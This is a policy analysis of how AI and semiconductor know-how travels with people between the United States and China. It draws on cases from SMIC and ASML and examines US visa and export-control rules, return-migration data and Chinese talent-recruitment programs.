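Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, a developer of language models. University researchers publish most of what they find, so a new graduate has few secrets to take home. Yang could bring mainly research skill and knowledge of the field and the people in it.

Yao Shunyu was a top researcher at OpenAI before he joined Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist, according to KrASIA. A top OpenAI researcher may know which unpublished methods the company tried and whether they worked. Even without disclosing any details, a chief scientist can use that knowledge to decide how a company should allocate its compute. Just knowing that a difficult approach has succeeded somewhere is useful.

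These careers show that people with American experience can reach the top of Chinese AI companies, but not how much difference that experience made. Nobody knows what Tencent would have built without Yao, or whether another founder would have done as well with Moonshot's staff and money. Chip manufacturing is a better test because outsiders can take a finished chip apart and measure it.

### Liang Mong-song at SMIC

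Liang Mong-song spent 17 years at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the world in advanced chipmaking, and later worked for Samsung. In 2017 he became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. According to Business Next, he agreed to join only if he could handpick 200 engineers from Taiwan and South Korea, and recruiting them took more than a year.

SMIC's *yield*, the share of chips that work, then improved quickly. Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process after a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced processes. At 28 nm, SMIC's yield rose from 60% to over 80%. At 14 nm, it rose from 3% to 95% in less than a year, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), a study for the AI Futures Project. That is about 32 times as many working chips from the same number of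 wafers. SMIC could already make some working chips at 14 nm, so it must have had most of the necessary machines and probably lacked people who knew how to adjust them.

Liang's earlier years at Samsung provide more direct evidence that knowledge moved with him. TSMC sued him and presented technical analyses of Samsung's chips. The chips had resembled IBM's, whose technology Samsung licensed, but became much closer to TSMC's after Liang left TSMC in 2009. Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015) presents the ruling as a win against an executive who leaked secrets. But according to Zafar's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*, TSMC did not convince the court that Liang had actively leaked them. The similarity of the chips is informative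 whether or not he leaked secrets, although TSMC had an interest in finding it.

At SMIC, Liang eventually reached the limits of the available machines. In December 2020 he threatened to resign in a letter to the board, which Zafar reproduces in translation. Liang wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of technology, from 28 nm to 7 nm, in about three years. They had also begun the hardest parts of 5 nm and 3 nm, but could not start full development until SMIC had an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and EUV machines print the finest ones. Liang had tried to buy an EUV machine through his connections from ASML, the only company that sells them, but the US government blocked the purchase.

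Liang apparently changed his mind about leaving (Fortune, 2021), and SMIC kept using older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. A 2023 Huawei phone chip used SMIC's 7 nm-class process, reportedly a close copy of TSMC's (Heise, *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*). TSMC had begun 7 nm production in 2018.

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), based on a teardown of a newer Huawei chip, established that SMIC has since refined the process without EUV. SemiAnalysis found that the refined version has about the same circuit density as TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. SMIC needs more steps to form each pattern, so its process is more expensive and less mature than TSMC's. Experienced people helped SMIC get much more out of the machines it had, but they could not make up for the lack of EUV machines, which it was unable to buy.

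### The engineers from ASML

China is trying to build its own EUV machine. A team that included former ASML engineers completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The recruits included recently retired engineers born in China, who worked under false names. Two people with knowledge of the project said that reverse-engineering ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML engineers. Lin Nan had been ASML's head of light source technology. His team at a Shanghai institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources within 18 months.

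The engineers could explain how the parts of the machine work together and which technical problems to expect, but they could not bring the parts themselves. The project took components from older ASML machines, bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries, and used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon of Japan. To try to learn what the recruits could not supply from memory, about 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts from lithography machines while a camera films each desk.

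The optics have been the hardest part to replace. Zeiss takes months to make the mirrors that ASML uses. A Chinese institute built an optical system good enough to get the prototype running, but the system still needed much refinement. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it.

An ASML engineer knows only a small part of what goes into an EUV machine. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to the AI Futures Project. The people who polish the mirrors work for a Zeiss subsidiary that makes the EUV optics and works exclusively with ASML, so hiring from ASML would not give China their experience. ASML also improved its machines by working closely with TSMC, whose engineers tested them on real wafers.

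ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and commercially available chips followed in 2019. The Chinese government wants working chips from its prototype by 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Low and colleagues matched the Chinese prototype to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008 and forecast large-scale commercial production between 2037 and 2039. Part of the gap arises because the earlier dates are for the first working chips. Low and colleagues think hired staff, stolen designs and advances in AI could bring their date forward.

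More recent news supports caution. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source with a claimed 90% of its components made in China. The light source produced only 15 watts and was three to five years from mass production (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). Commercial chipmaking requires far more power, and experts doubted that China could develop a viable machine within a decade (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

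Even simpler machines are hard to make in quantity. China has started producing its own immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind of DUV, according to a source cited by The Straits Times (2026). But *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output of lithography machines at about five a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

If a new employer already has chips, an AI developer's knowledge can take effect much sooner than a lithography engineer's. AI developers work mainly with software, which the employer can rewrite without thousands of specialised suppliers.

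### What limits the value of a recruit

Much of what a company knows is spread across its staff, so one person can take only part of it. Liang seems to have understood this when he asked for 200 engineers of his own choosing, but they were only a tenth of the number he later credited with SMIC's progress. In AI, the founders of Anthropic left OpenAI as a group. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that they had been there for two to four years, and argues that frontier companies constantly absorb new talent while losing operational understanding. People who move together can divide up work as they did before and check one another's memories, while a lone recruit first has to teach new colleagues.

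The recruit also leaves behind the old employer's code, data and monitoring systems. The new employer can replace them faster because the recruit knows what to build, but it still needs capable engineers. A government that hires one famous researcher for an institute with few engineers and little compute should expect much less than Tencent can expect from Yao.

Specific facts about AI training can also lose their value within months. An engineer who left DeepSeek before it published its two methods for preventing loss spikes could have given a rival a real advantage by explaining them, but after publication the rival could read about them. Knowledge of lithography lasts longer. A retired ASML engineer can still help a project that is trying to reproduce a machine from years ago, whereas an AI researcher who retired at the same time would know little about current training methods. Skill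 in designing experiments and finding faults probably stays useful longer than specific facts about training.

Open-weight models spread a lot of knowledge without anyone changing jobs. They reveal a model's design and the end result of its training, and developers can adapt them, as the work on Huawei chips showed. Developers can also use *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another, to copy some of a stronger model's abilities without knowing how the other company produced them. But they then depend on continued access to stronger models and may still be unable to train one from scratch. This is a serious weakness for a state that wants a latent capability, because access could end just when the state decides to build.

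China is well placed to learn from open sources because it has many engineers who can test published methods on their own hardware. DeepSeek, for example, has many staff who were trained in China. A country with few experienced engineers can download the same papers and models, but will find it harder to tell which advice applies to its own chips and data, or why a published method has failed. A few good recruits could make a greater difference there, provided the country can give them enough compute and enough people to train.

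## Visa rules and export controls on people

The United States tries to keep AI and chip know-how out of China partly by controlling people. Visa rules determine who may study and work in the country, deemed-export rules limit what foreign staff may learn there, and two more rules restrict what Americans may do for Chinese employers. These rules mostly affect students and newly hired workers. Experienced researchers face few legal obstacles to leaving an American AI company for a Chinese one, although they usually have the most know-how.

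A hypothetical student, Zhao, shows how the rules fit together. She is a Chinese citizen who earned her undergraduate degree at a Chinese university and interned at Alibaba for one summer. An American university has just admitted her to a doctoral program in machine learning, and she hopes to work at an American AI company after graduating.

### Proclamation 10043

President Donald Trump issued Proclamation 10043 in May 2020, and it remains in force. It bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States on student (F) or exchange-visitor (J) visas for graduate study or research if they have certain links to an entity that "implements or supports" China's "military-civil fusion strategy". The immigration law firm BAL summarises the definition of this strategy as action by China or on its orders to acquire foreign technology and use it to strengthen its military. Funding, employment, study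 and research all count as links, even if they ended years ago, according to Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials*.

The consular officer handling Zhao's application must consider her level of study, her field and her past. Undergraduates are exempt, as are students in fields that do not contribute to the strategy, but Zhao is a graduate student in machine learning. Her case therefore depends on whether she has links to certain entities, which the proclamation does not name. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* cites student reports that officers may have refused people because they had attended certain Chinese universities as undergraduates. The University of Massachusetts (2020) warns that the risk is higher for graduates of universities run by China's industry ministry and for holders of China Scholarship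 Council grants.

Zhao's internship could hurt her chances of getting a visa more than her degree. In June 2026 the US Defense Department published a new list of 188 "Chinese military companies", which includes Alibaba and Baidu. The department uses the list to decide which companies it will not do business with, but it also calls Alibaba a "military-civil fusion contributor", citing the company's affiliation with the industry ministry. That label is very close to the proclamation's wording. Alibaba has sued to get off the list. If consular officers follow the list, a rule that began with military research could exclude students who had summer jobs at ordinary technology companies.

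The proclamation restricts entry, so it does not cover people already in the country. A Chinese student who arrives as an undergraduate may be able to stay for a doctorate without facing the check, provided she does not go home and need a new visa. If Zhao gets in, she faces the same risk each time she leaves and has to apply again. The proclamation also covers only student and exchange visas, so it does not apply to an engineer with military links who enters on a work visa.

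The visa restriction has directly affected few people. The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas under it by September 2020, according to The Express Tribune's *US has canceled more than 1,000 visas for Chinese nationals* (2020). It refused another 1,964 in fiscal year 2021, according to Chodorow Law Offices, which is less than 2% of the number of Chinese graduate students now in the United States. These figures fit the Trump administration's statement at the time, quoted by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), that it was worried about "a small subset" of Chinese applicants. But nobody knows how many students chose another country because they expected a refusal.

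### Revocations and shorter stays

A visa allows a student to travel to the United States and ask to enter, while a separate legal status allows her to remain. The government can therefore revoke Zhao's visa without necessarily forcing her to leave at once, though she may be unable to return if she travels abroad.

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields", according to WBHM's *Rubio says U.S. will 'aggressively' revoke visas for many Chinese students*. He did not define either group. Two weeks later Trump posted that Chinese students would keep their access to American universities under a pending trade deal, as APS News' *Chinese students to retain visas; National Academies seeks to cut red tape* (2025) reports. Students can't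 easily plan a doctorate, which takes years, around a security rule that can become part of a tariff negotiation.

Earlier that spring, the Department of Homeland Security had taken the more drastic step of terminating students' records in SEVIS, the database that schools and immigration officials use to track foreign students, which put their legal status in doubt. AAU's *Policy actions against international students* reports more than 4,736 terminations by 10 April 2025, many over minor infractions or participation in protests. Students and universities filed at least 100 lawsuits, judges issued dozens of restraining orders, and the administration restored thousands of records. The terminations had no particular connection to China or AI, but they affected the pool of students from which AI companies recruit.

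Foreign doctoral students have traditionally been able to stay for as long as their course lasts. In July 2026 DHS issued a final rule replacing this with a fixed term of no more than four years. DHS adopted the proposal largely unchanged after it drew nearly 22,000 comments, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Many doctorates take longer than four years, and the average in physics is six, according to APS News (2025). A student like Zhao might therefore have to ask the government for more time just as her research was producing its main results.

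A federal judge blocked the rule on 14 September 2026, the day before it was due to take effect (University at Buffalo, *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause*). According to Utah State University, the order applies nationwide until the court changes it, a higher court overturns it or the case ends. The first Trump administration proposed similar rules in 2020, and President Biden withdrew them in 2021 (TIME). For now, Zhao can finish her doctorate under the old rules.

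### Taking a job

After graduating, Zhao could start work without a work visa through Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets foreign students take jobs in their field. *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026) explains that OPT lasts up to 12 months at each level of education, with another 24 for graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. That gives an employer three years to seek a longer-term visa for her, usually the H-1B for skilled workers.

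In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. It seemed at first to cover everyone, but a month later the immigration service explained that it applied only to workers outside the country, so an employer hiring Zhao straight from her doctorate would not have paid it. AIP's *Visa and immigration policy* tracks the court cases over the fee. A judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, but one in Massachusetts ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax. Trump extended it for another year that September, a third judge then blocked it, and DHS has suspended it while the cases continue.

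DHS has meanwhile proposed a replacement that would reach Zhao. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition subject to the annual limit on H-1B visas, and *DHS Proposes New $103,265 H-1B Fee* confirms that it would make no difference whether the worker was already in the country. DHS calculated the amount as follows:

$8,777,488,035 in costs ÷ 85,000 petitions = $103,264.57, rounded to $103,265

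The costs are a share of what six parts of the federal government spend on the immigration system, including its courts and border inspections. The calculation excludes the cost of handling Zhao's own petition. Under the law, fees should recover the cost of immigration services, and AIP expects lawsuits over whether the law can be read this broadly.

In October 2026, DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* also proposed charging $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. If the two-year extension counts as a later period, keeping Zhao through OPT and then an H-1B visa would cost $203,265 in these fees alone.

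A leading AI company could easily pay the H-1B fee for a researcher it wanted, because it spends far more on the chips she would use. A start-up might hire someone else. Universities and nonprofit research organisations would not pay the fee, since the annual limit does not apply to them. Zhao could also avoid it with an O-1 visa for people of "extraordinary ability", which the law firm Akerman suggests as an option for Chinese nationals. A good publication record would help her qualify, so the strongest researchers have the best chance of avoiding the fee.

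None of these charges depends on whether a worker has military links. DHS justifies the OPT fees as a way to reduce fraud and protect American workers from cheap competition. It makes more sense to treat the charges as a possible harm to American AI than as a way to deny know-how to China.

### What Zhao may learn at work

Once Zhao has a job, the deemed-export rule limits what technology her employer may share with her. A company can "release" technology by discussing it or letting someone read a design, even on its own premises. If the Commerce Department requires a licence to send a technology to China, the company generally needs one before showing it to Zhao. The company must address this before she starts, because it has to state on an H-1B or O-1 petition whether such a licence is required. If one is, the company can apply for it or keep her away from the technology.

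The deemed export rule hardly affects university researchers whose results the university intends to publish, because it does not cover such research. It matters most in companies that design chips or the machines for making them. Even there it has a large gap, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security exempted deemed exports from the licence requirements for advanced AI chips that it introduced in 2022 and 2023. Older controls on chip technology continued to apply to foreign staff.

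The rule is even weaker for a company that trains language models. Much of what Zhao would learn there, such as how to mix training data or recover from a loss spike, is not on the list of technologies that need a licence for China. Secret model parameters are no longer on the list either. Many companies choose to restrict access to their secrets anyway.

The rule also depends on citizenship and residence in a way that has little to do with risk. BIS goes by the country where a person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. If Zhao became a Canadian citizen, BIS would treat sharing technology with her as an export to Canada. Once she becomes a permanent resident of the United States by getting a green card, the rule no longer applies to her. She would still need a licence to pass controlled technology to a company in China, even from memory, but officials are unlikely to learn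 of a conversation in a Shanghai laboratory.

### What Americans may do for China

A green card also makes Zhao a "US person", a category that includes American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. Since October 2022, US persons have needed a licence to support the development or production of chips at factories in China that make advanced memory chips or logic chips with processes of 16 or 14 nm and below. Zhao could therefore learn more in the United States than before but would have less freedom to use that knowledge at a chip factory in China.

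Within days of this rule, the American equipment makers KLA and Lam Research withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory, China's largest maker of flash memory, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. They had to choose between their jobs and their legal status as Americans. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC after a career in Silicon Valley, eventually gave up his American citizenship.

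The effect on Chinese chip production is much harder to measure because BIS restricted exports of chip-making equipment in the same package, so a factory that fell behind could have been short of engineers, machines or both. The departures did not stop SMIC, the most advanced Chinese chipmaker, whose 7 nm-class process appeared in a Huawei phone less than a year later. SMIC relied heavily on Liang Mong-song and other engineers from Taiwan and South Korea, who are not US persons unless they hold an American passport or green card. Factories that depended on American service engineers to keep their machines running probably suffered more.

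BIS narrowed the rule in October 2023 by exempting individuals who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, though those companies must still comply with export controls. The rule now mainly affects Americans who work directly for Chinese employers, and only in chipmaking. Under this rule, Zhao could resign and train language models for Tencent without a licence, unless the work supported weapons or military intelligence. Yao Shunyu made a similar move from OpenAI to Tencent.

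If Zhao became a professor instead, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 would also apply. It bars researchers from receiving federal grants while they belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". The term covers programs linked to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia that offer money or other benefits in return for objectionable commitments, such as transferring intellectual property without permission or hiding the arrangement from the researcher's university. It does not cover publishing a paper with a colleague in Beijing. Applicants and their universities must both certify that the applicant is not in such a program.

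The ban works best against a second, part-time job in China. It does not restrict Zhao if she works for a company with no federal funding or gives up her American post and moves to China full time. In some cases it could backfire, because a professor who can no longer spend summers at a Chinese laboratory might move there permanently.

### How allies approach the problem

Taiwan's rules target experienced staff more directly. Chinese companies need permission to operate there, and prosecutors pursue those that recruit engineers through disguised local offices. In March 2025 investigators accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa as a front for hiring in Taiwan, and named it among 11 Chinese companies under investigation for poaching. Taiwan also amended its National Security Act in 2022 to punish passing core technologies to China with up to 12 years in prison. These laws would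 have made it riskier to recruit engineers as Liang did for SMIC, though they have little effect once an engineer has settled in Shanghai.

Under the United Kingdom's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, citizens of most countries need a certificate before they can begin postgraduate study or research in subjects with possible military uses. The government extended the scheme from students to visiting and employed researchers in 2021. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other allies are exempt. The Dutch government published a draft law in 2025 that would require screening before people work with sensitive technology at universities and research institutes. Both approaches assess individuals in specific subjects, so they are narrower than a fee on all foreign workers, and neither would apply to an engineer who leaves ASML to work in Shenzhen.

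### Whether restrictions drive scientists away

The strongest evidence that restrictions can drive scientists away concerns the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign that ran from 2018 to 2022 and was meant to counter espionage and trade secret theft. The department also charged more than two dozen academics, according to TIME, often for failing to disclose ties to China, and many of the cases collapsed.

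Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, used publication records to count scientists of Chinese descent who gave up an American affiliation for one abroad. The number rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, growing faster after 2018. They also surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers in the United States and 61% had thought about leaving.

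Based on the survey, fear is a plausible reason for some of the departures. But worried people may have been more willing to respond, and most people who consider leaving stay. Departures also began to rise well before 2018, while the number of Chinese scientists in the United States and the quality of jobs in China were both growing. Pandemic travel rules disrupted the last two years of the count. The data are consistent with the China Initiative having sped up an existing trend, but do not show by how much.

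Stay rates for doctoral graduates show the same trend. In the early 2000s, more than 90% of Chinese citizens with American doctorates in science and engineering were still in the United States five years later. SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, puts the rate for more recent graduates at roughly 83% as of 2023. The share who left therefore rose from under 10% to about 17%.

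AI researchers seem to have been slightly more likely to stay, since Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87% of their 2019 group did. But that group had already published at a leading conference, and younger researchers may behave differently. A doctoral student in Texas told KrASIA that about 70% of the AI researchers around them stayed and 30% went back. One student's impression is poor evidence, but it describes a cohort that the larger studies do not yet cover.

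The SCCEI brief also summarises a 2026 working paper by Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou on scientists who return to China and what happens after they do. They used more than 600,000 papers published in highly selective journals from 2003 to 2022, inferred ethnicity from authors' names, and counted ethnically Chinese scientists as returnees when their affiliation changed from abroad to China. Annual returns rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and more than half of all returnees came from the United States.

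After scientists in China first wrote a paper with a returnee, the quality of their work, judged by citations, rose by about 8% in the year of the paper and 15% three years later. Ru and colleagues looked at scientists who already had co-authors abroad, which makes it less likely that the gain came just from working with foreigners. If the result holds for AI, a researcher whom the United States drives out could improve the work of several others in China. However, the journals in the study covered chemistry, physics and the life sciences, and the tendency for better scientists to return came almost entirely from chemistry.

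Foreign competition for staff makes all these figures harder to interpret. Chinese universities and companies have improved their offers in the same years that American rules became stricter. Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies now give employees shares to keep them. A Chinese student at Princeton who was considering ByteDance told KrASIA, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China, too." Visa trouble could sway such a decision only because a good job is available in China.

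### Students since 2025

The latest enrolment data show fewer Chinese students, but the fall does not closely match the restrictions. *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (Childs, 2026) gives the numbers for the 2025/26 academic year. The last column comes from Huxiu's *中国赴美留学少了一半，全球首次大降温，最新门户开放报告数据惊人* (2026), which compared the same survey with earlier years.

| Chinese students in the US | 2025/26 | Change in one year | Change since peak |
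|---|---|---|---|
| All | 254,458 | −4% | −31.7% |
| Undergraduates | 74,594 | −5% | −49.9% |
| Graduate students | 114,043 | −5% | −16.8% |
| On OPT | 61,545 | −1% | not given |

The total has fallen for six years in a row, so the decline began long before Rubio's announcement. The decline has been steepest among undergraduates, whom Proclamation 10043 exempts, and far smaller among graduate students, whom it targets. The pandemic, the cost of an American degree and better universities at home have probably all reduced the total more than the proclamation has. The proclamation could still have excluded a few important researchers without noticeably changing these figures.

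Chinese students have moved toward the subjects that matter most for AI. About 59,000 of them, or 23.3%, now study mathematics or computer science, while the share studying business has dropped from 29% to 10.7%.

Data for all countries suggest that master's students are the most sensitive to recent changes. Their number fell by 22% in 2025/26, while the number of doctoral students rose by 3%. Master's students usually pay for a short course and count on working afterwards to recover the cost, whereas American universities usually pay science doctoral students. Frontier AI research depends more on people with doctorates, so the fall in student numbers overstates the immediate loss to AI. However, many doctoral students started before 2025, so their total would stay high for several years even if new admissions dropped.

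New enrolments are an earlier sign of decline. The number of new international students fell by 18% in 2025/26. A survey of 809 institutions in autumn 2026 found another fall of 15%, according to The Korea Times' *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026). If that holds for all institutions, the number of new students is now about 30% lower than two years earlier. Universities blamed visa applications, travel restrictions, costs and the appeal of other countries. Asked about limits on OPT, 95% expected students to consider other countries. The institutions have an interest in keeping OPT, but their prediction is reasonable, since the chance to work is a large part of what an American degree offers.

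### Are the restrictions worth it?

The White House defended the 2020 proclamation by saying that China uses graduate students to steal technology, which threatens American security and prosperity. A student can also learn openly in an American laboratory and later use the same skills in a Chinese weapons program. The proclamation is an attempt to avoid training such students, so supporters need not believe that most students are spies.

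Cases from chipmaking support the claim that know-how moves with people. Former ASML engineers were essential to China's EUV prototype, and Liang seems to have brought TSMC's methods to Samsung. But these were senior staff with years of practical experience, and student visa rules do not affect such people. To stop similar moves in AI, a government would have to restrict people who already work at the leading companies, which the United States has mostly not tried to do.

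Refusing to train students is also less effective against China than it once was. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网, and more than half of DeepSeek's authors had never worked at an institution abroad. If an officer refuses Zhao a visa, she can probably do her doctorate at Tsinghua and then join ByteDance. The refusal would deny her some experience, but the United States would lose a likely long-term resident.

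A country with weaker universities would find it harder to make up for such a refusal. The United States fully bans Iranian citizens from entry, with few exceptions beyond people who also hold a passport from a country outside the ban, according to the University at Buffalo. The UN has also limited training for Iranians and North Koreans in sensitive nuclear fields. An Iranian student may find a good doctoral program in Europe or China instead, so even a total American ban is fully effective only if other countries cooperate.

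Critics think the restrictions harm the United States more than they protect it. Matt Sheehan told KrASIA that Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of American AI research, and that nothing they could steal is likely to match that contribution. He wants to make it easier for Chinese citizens with doctorates to work in the United States. Damien Ma has called for repealing the 2020 proclamation for similar reasons.

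Sheehan's comparison is a strong argument against excluding Chinese researchers in general, but a weaker one against a narrow rule, which gives up only a small part of their contribution. Suppose 10,000 Chinese students apply for American doctorates and 50 of them would later take valuable know-how to the Chinese military. If visa officers refuse the 500 applicants with the most suspicious records and catch half of the 50, they stop 25 harmful students and turn away 475 harmless ones. At a stay rate of 83%, about 394 of the 475 would have settled in the United States, or roughly 16 for each harmful student stopped.

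These numbers are invented, and the real proportions are unknown outside government and perhaps inside it. But they show what the two sides would need to know to settle their disagreement. The proclamation is worthwhile if stopping one harmful student matters more than losing 16 good researchers, after allowing for what the harmful student can learn elsewhere. Better evidence about individuals would improve that ratio, while a broad list of suspect employers makes it worse. For example, adding every former Alibaba intern to the 500 would probably turn away many more people like Zhao for each additional person who meant to help the military.

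## China's programs to recruit researchers from abroad

China's national programs to recruit researchers from abroad date from the 1990s, and cities and even city districts now run their own. Several levels of government may therefore compete to pay for a Chinese researcher's move home from an American university. These programs have brought back thousands of good young scientists, but they have had much less success with the best Chinese scientists abroad and with foreigners. There is little direct evidence of their effect on AI.

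### From the Thousand Talents Plan to Qiming

The Chinese Academy of Sciences began recruiting scientists under 45 through its Hundred Talents Program in 1994, according to *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of Chinese Science System* (2019). The Thousand Talents Plan, which the Communist Party's leadership launched in 2008, also sought executives and entrepreneurs. *Academic Career Development of Chinese Returnees With Overseas Ph.D. Degrees* reports that the plan offered a living allowance of 1 million yuan and at least 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) to set up a laboratory, and had attracted more than 8,000 people by 2018. Employers had to find jobs for the spouses of foreign recruits or pay an equivalent salary, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Chip war*.

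Many senior recruits did not move to China full-time. The plan often allowed or even encouraged them to keep their American posts while working in China, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). This made established professors easier to recruit, but Chinese universities got only part of their time. It also led the US Justice Department to suspect that the plan was being used for espionage and theft.

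The branch for researchers under 40, known as Young Thousand Talents, began in 2010 and required full-time work in China. According to *Bootstrapping Science?* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2022), a Chinese university or institute first found a candidate and submitted an application. Experts then reviewed the applications and interviewed the most promising candidates, and a central office made the final decision. Successful candidates received a bonus of 500,000 yuan and could apply for another 1 million to 3 million yuan for research.

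Between 2011 and 2017 the young researchers' program received 16,190 applications and selected 3,589 people, of whom 3,083 took up their posts. About 39% of those selected had earned their doctorates in China and 34% in the United States. Almost all had done research in a rich country after their doctorates. China had therefore educated many of these recruits through the doctorate, and they were returning after a few years abroad.

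China stopped promoting the Thousand Talents Plan in 2018, while American authorities were investigating scientists. In 2019 it renamed the plan and stopped publishing lists of successful applicants. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reports that the government quietly revived the plan about two years after promotion ended. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs the plan's main successor, Qiming. Its benefits include subsidies for buying a home and typical signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan, according to Tech Wire Asia. People describing themselves as recruiters have advertised Qiming on LinkedIn and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site.

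Qiming's secrecy protects recruits from foreign investigators but also prevents outsiders from finding out whether the program works. The studies that follow individual award winners all rely on lists China published before it renamed the plan.

### The national fund for young scientists

A more open scheme has taken over much of the work of Young Thousand Talents, the program for young researchers. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's main funder of basic research, has run an overseas fund for young scientists on very similar terms since 2021. Applicants for 2026 must have been born in 1986 or later, hold a doctorate and normally have worked abroad for at least three years since earning it. The fund pays 1 million to 3 million yuan for research. Recipients must give up any job abroad and work full time in China for at least three years.

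The state sets these terms, but employers compete by offering their own salaries and research money. BAQIS's *北京量子院诚邀海外英才申报2026年优青(海外)项目* (2025), an advertisement by a quantum research institute in Beijing, offers a salary of at least 700,000 yuan a year. The institute also offers at least 3 million yuan in research money for a theorist and 10 million for an experimentalist, which may be several times what the national fund contributes. The advertisement explicitly invites foreigners with no Chinese ancestry.

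A satellite research institute in Shanghai is recruiting AI researchers, among others, through the same fund. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Microsat Academy seeks top overseas PhDs* (2026) lists a permanent staff post, a temporary apartment or rent subsidy, interest-free loans toward a home, and school places for children. The institute also helps recruits get a Shanghai *hukou*, the household registration that gives access to many local services. A hukou in Shanghai or Beijing is hard to get, and no foreign employer can offer one, so for some Chinese families it may matter as much as the salary.

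### Applying to Shanghai's 2026 program

Cities began building their own programs around the national plan as soon as it started. Beijing launched one for its technology district in 2008 and another for overseas talent in 2009, according to *The Evolution of China's Foreign Talent Policy*. Shanghai's equivalent is the Pujiang program. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Applications open for the 2026 Shanghai Magnolia Talent Program Pujiang Project* (2026) lists AI as one of eight fields where the city urgently needs people.

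Applicants must have studied overseas and be no older than 45. Researchers already in China must have entered after 1 January 2023, and company founders after 1 January 2022. People still abroad may apply if they have reached an understanding with a Shanghai employer or have agreed in principle to set up a business in one of the city's business parks. Zhao, the hypothetical doctoral student from the previous section, could apply straight after her American doctorate if a Shanghai university offered her a job. To apply to the national fund, she would normally have to work abroad for three more years first.

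Because of the entry dates, Shanghai may pay people who came back more than three years before the grant begins. The grant may persuade them to stay, but it may have had nothing to do with their decision to return. Counting every winner as someone the program attracted will therefore exaggerate its effect.

An organisation registered in Shanghai must check and submit a researcher's application, and it is responsible for the applicant's eligibility. For the urgently needed fields, an organisation must also recommend the applicant on merit. This year applicants had until 14 August to pass an eligibility check and until 21 August to complete the application. The city then reviews applications in two rounds.

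An individual winner receives 300,000 yuan (about $44,000) for a two-year project. A team in one of the urgently needed fields receives 500,000 yuan and must have at least three members, so each gets at most 167,000 yuan. Even the individual grant is less than half the Beijing quantum institute's minimum annual salary. The grant alone is too small to persuade many people to move between continents, and works better as an addition to a job offer.

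The call offers no housing or family support, but a recruit may get these from an employer or a district. Qingpu, a district in western Shanghai, offers qualifying chip specialists up to 5 million yuan toward buying a home and help finding a job for their spouse, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Measures to attract global talents for Shanghai's Qingpu district* (2024). It also pays a person or institution up to 500,000 yuan for introducing a high-level recruit, which can be more than the recruit gets from the Pujiang program.

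In return, winners must work full time in Shanghai and spend at least nine months a year there. They may not use the grant for research the government has already funded. The nine-month rule allows visits abroad but prevents winners from holding their main job in another country, as many senior Thousand Talents recruits did.

### The K visa and the 15th Five-Year Plan

Foreigners can get a K visa without a sponsor, whereas the national fund and the Pujiang program depend on an employer or a business park. China introduced the visa on 1 October 2025 for young people in science and technology, and it allows long stays and repeated entry. Kwan, in *The Wave of Chinese Researchers Returning Home under the Trump Administration*, expects it to help both foreigners and people of Chinese origin who have taken another citizenship. It may especially help the second group, because China does not recognise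 dual citizenship and a researcher who became American needs a visa to return. The visa does not come with a salary or laboratory, so its main benefit is that people can come and look for work.

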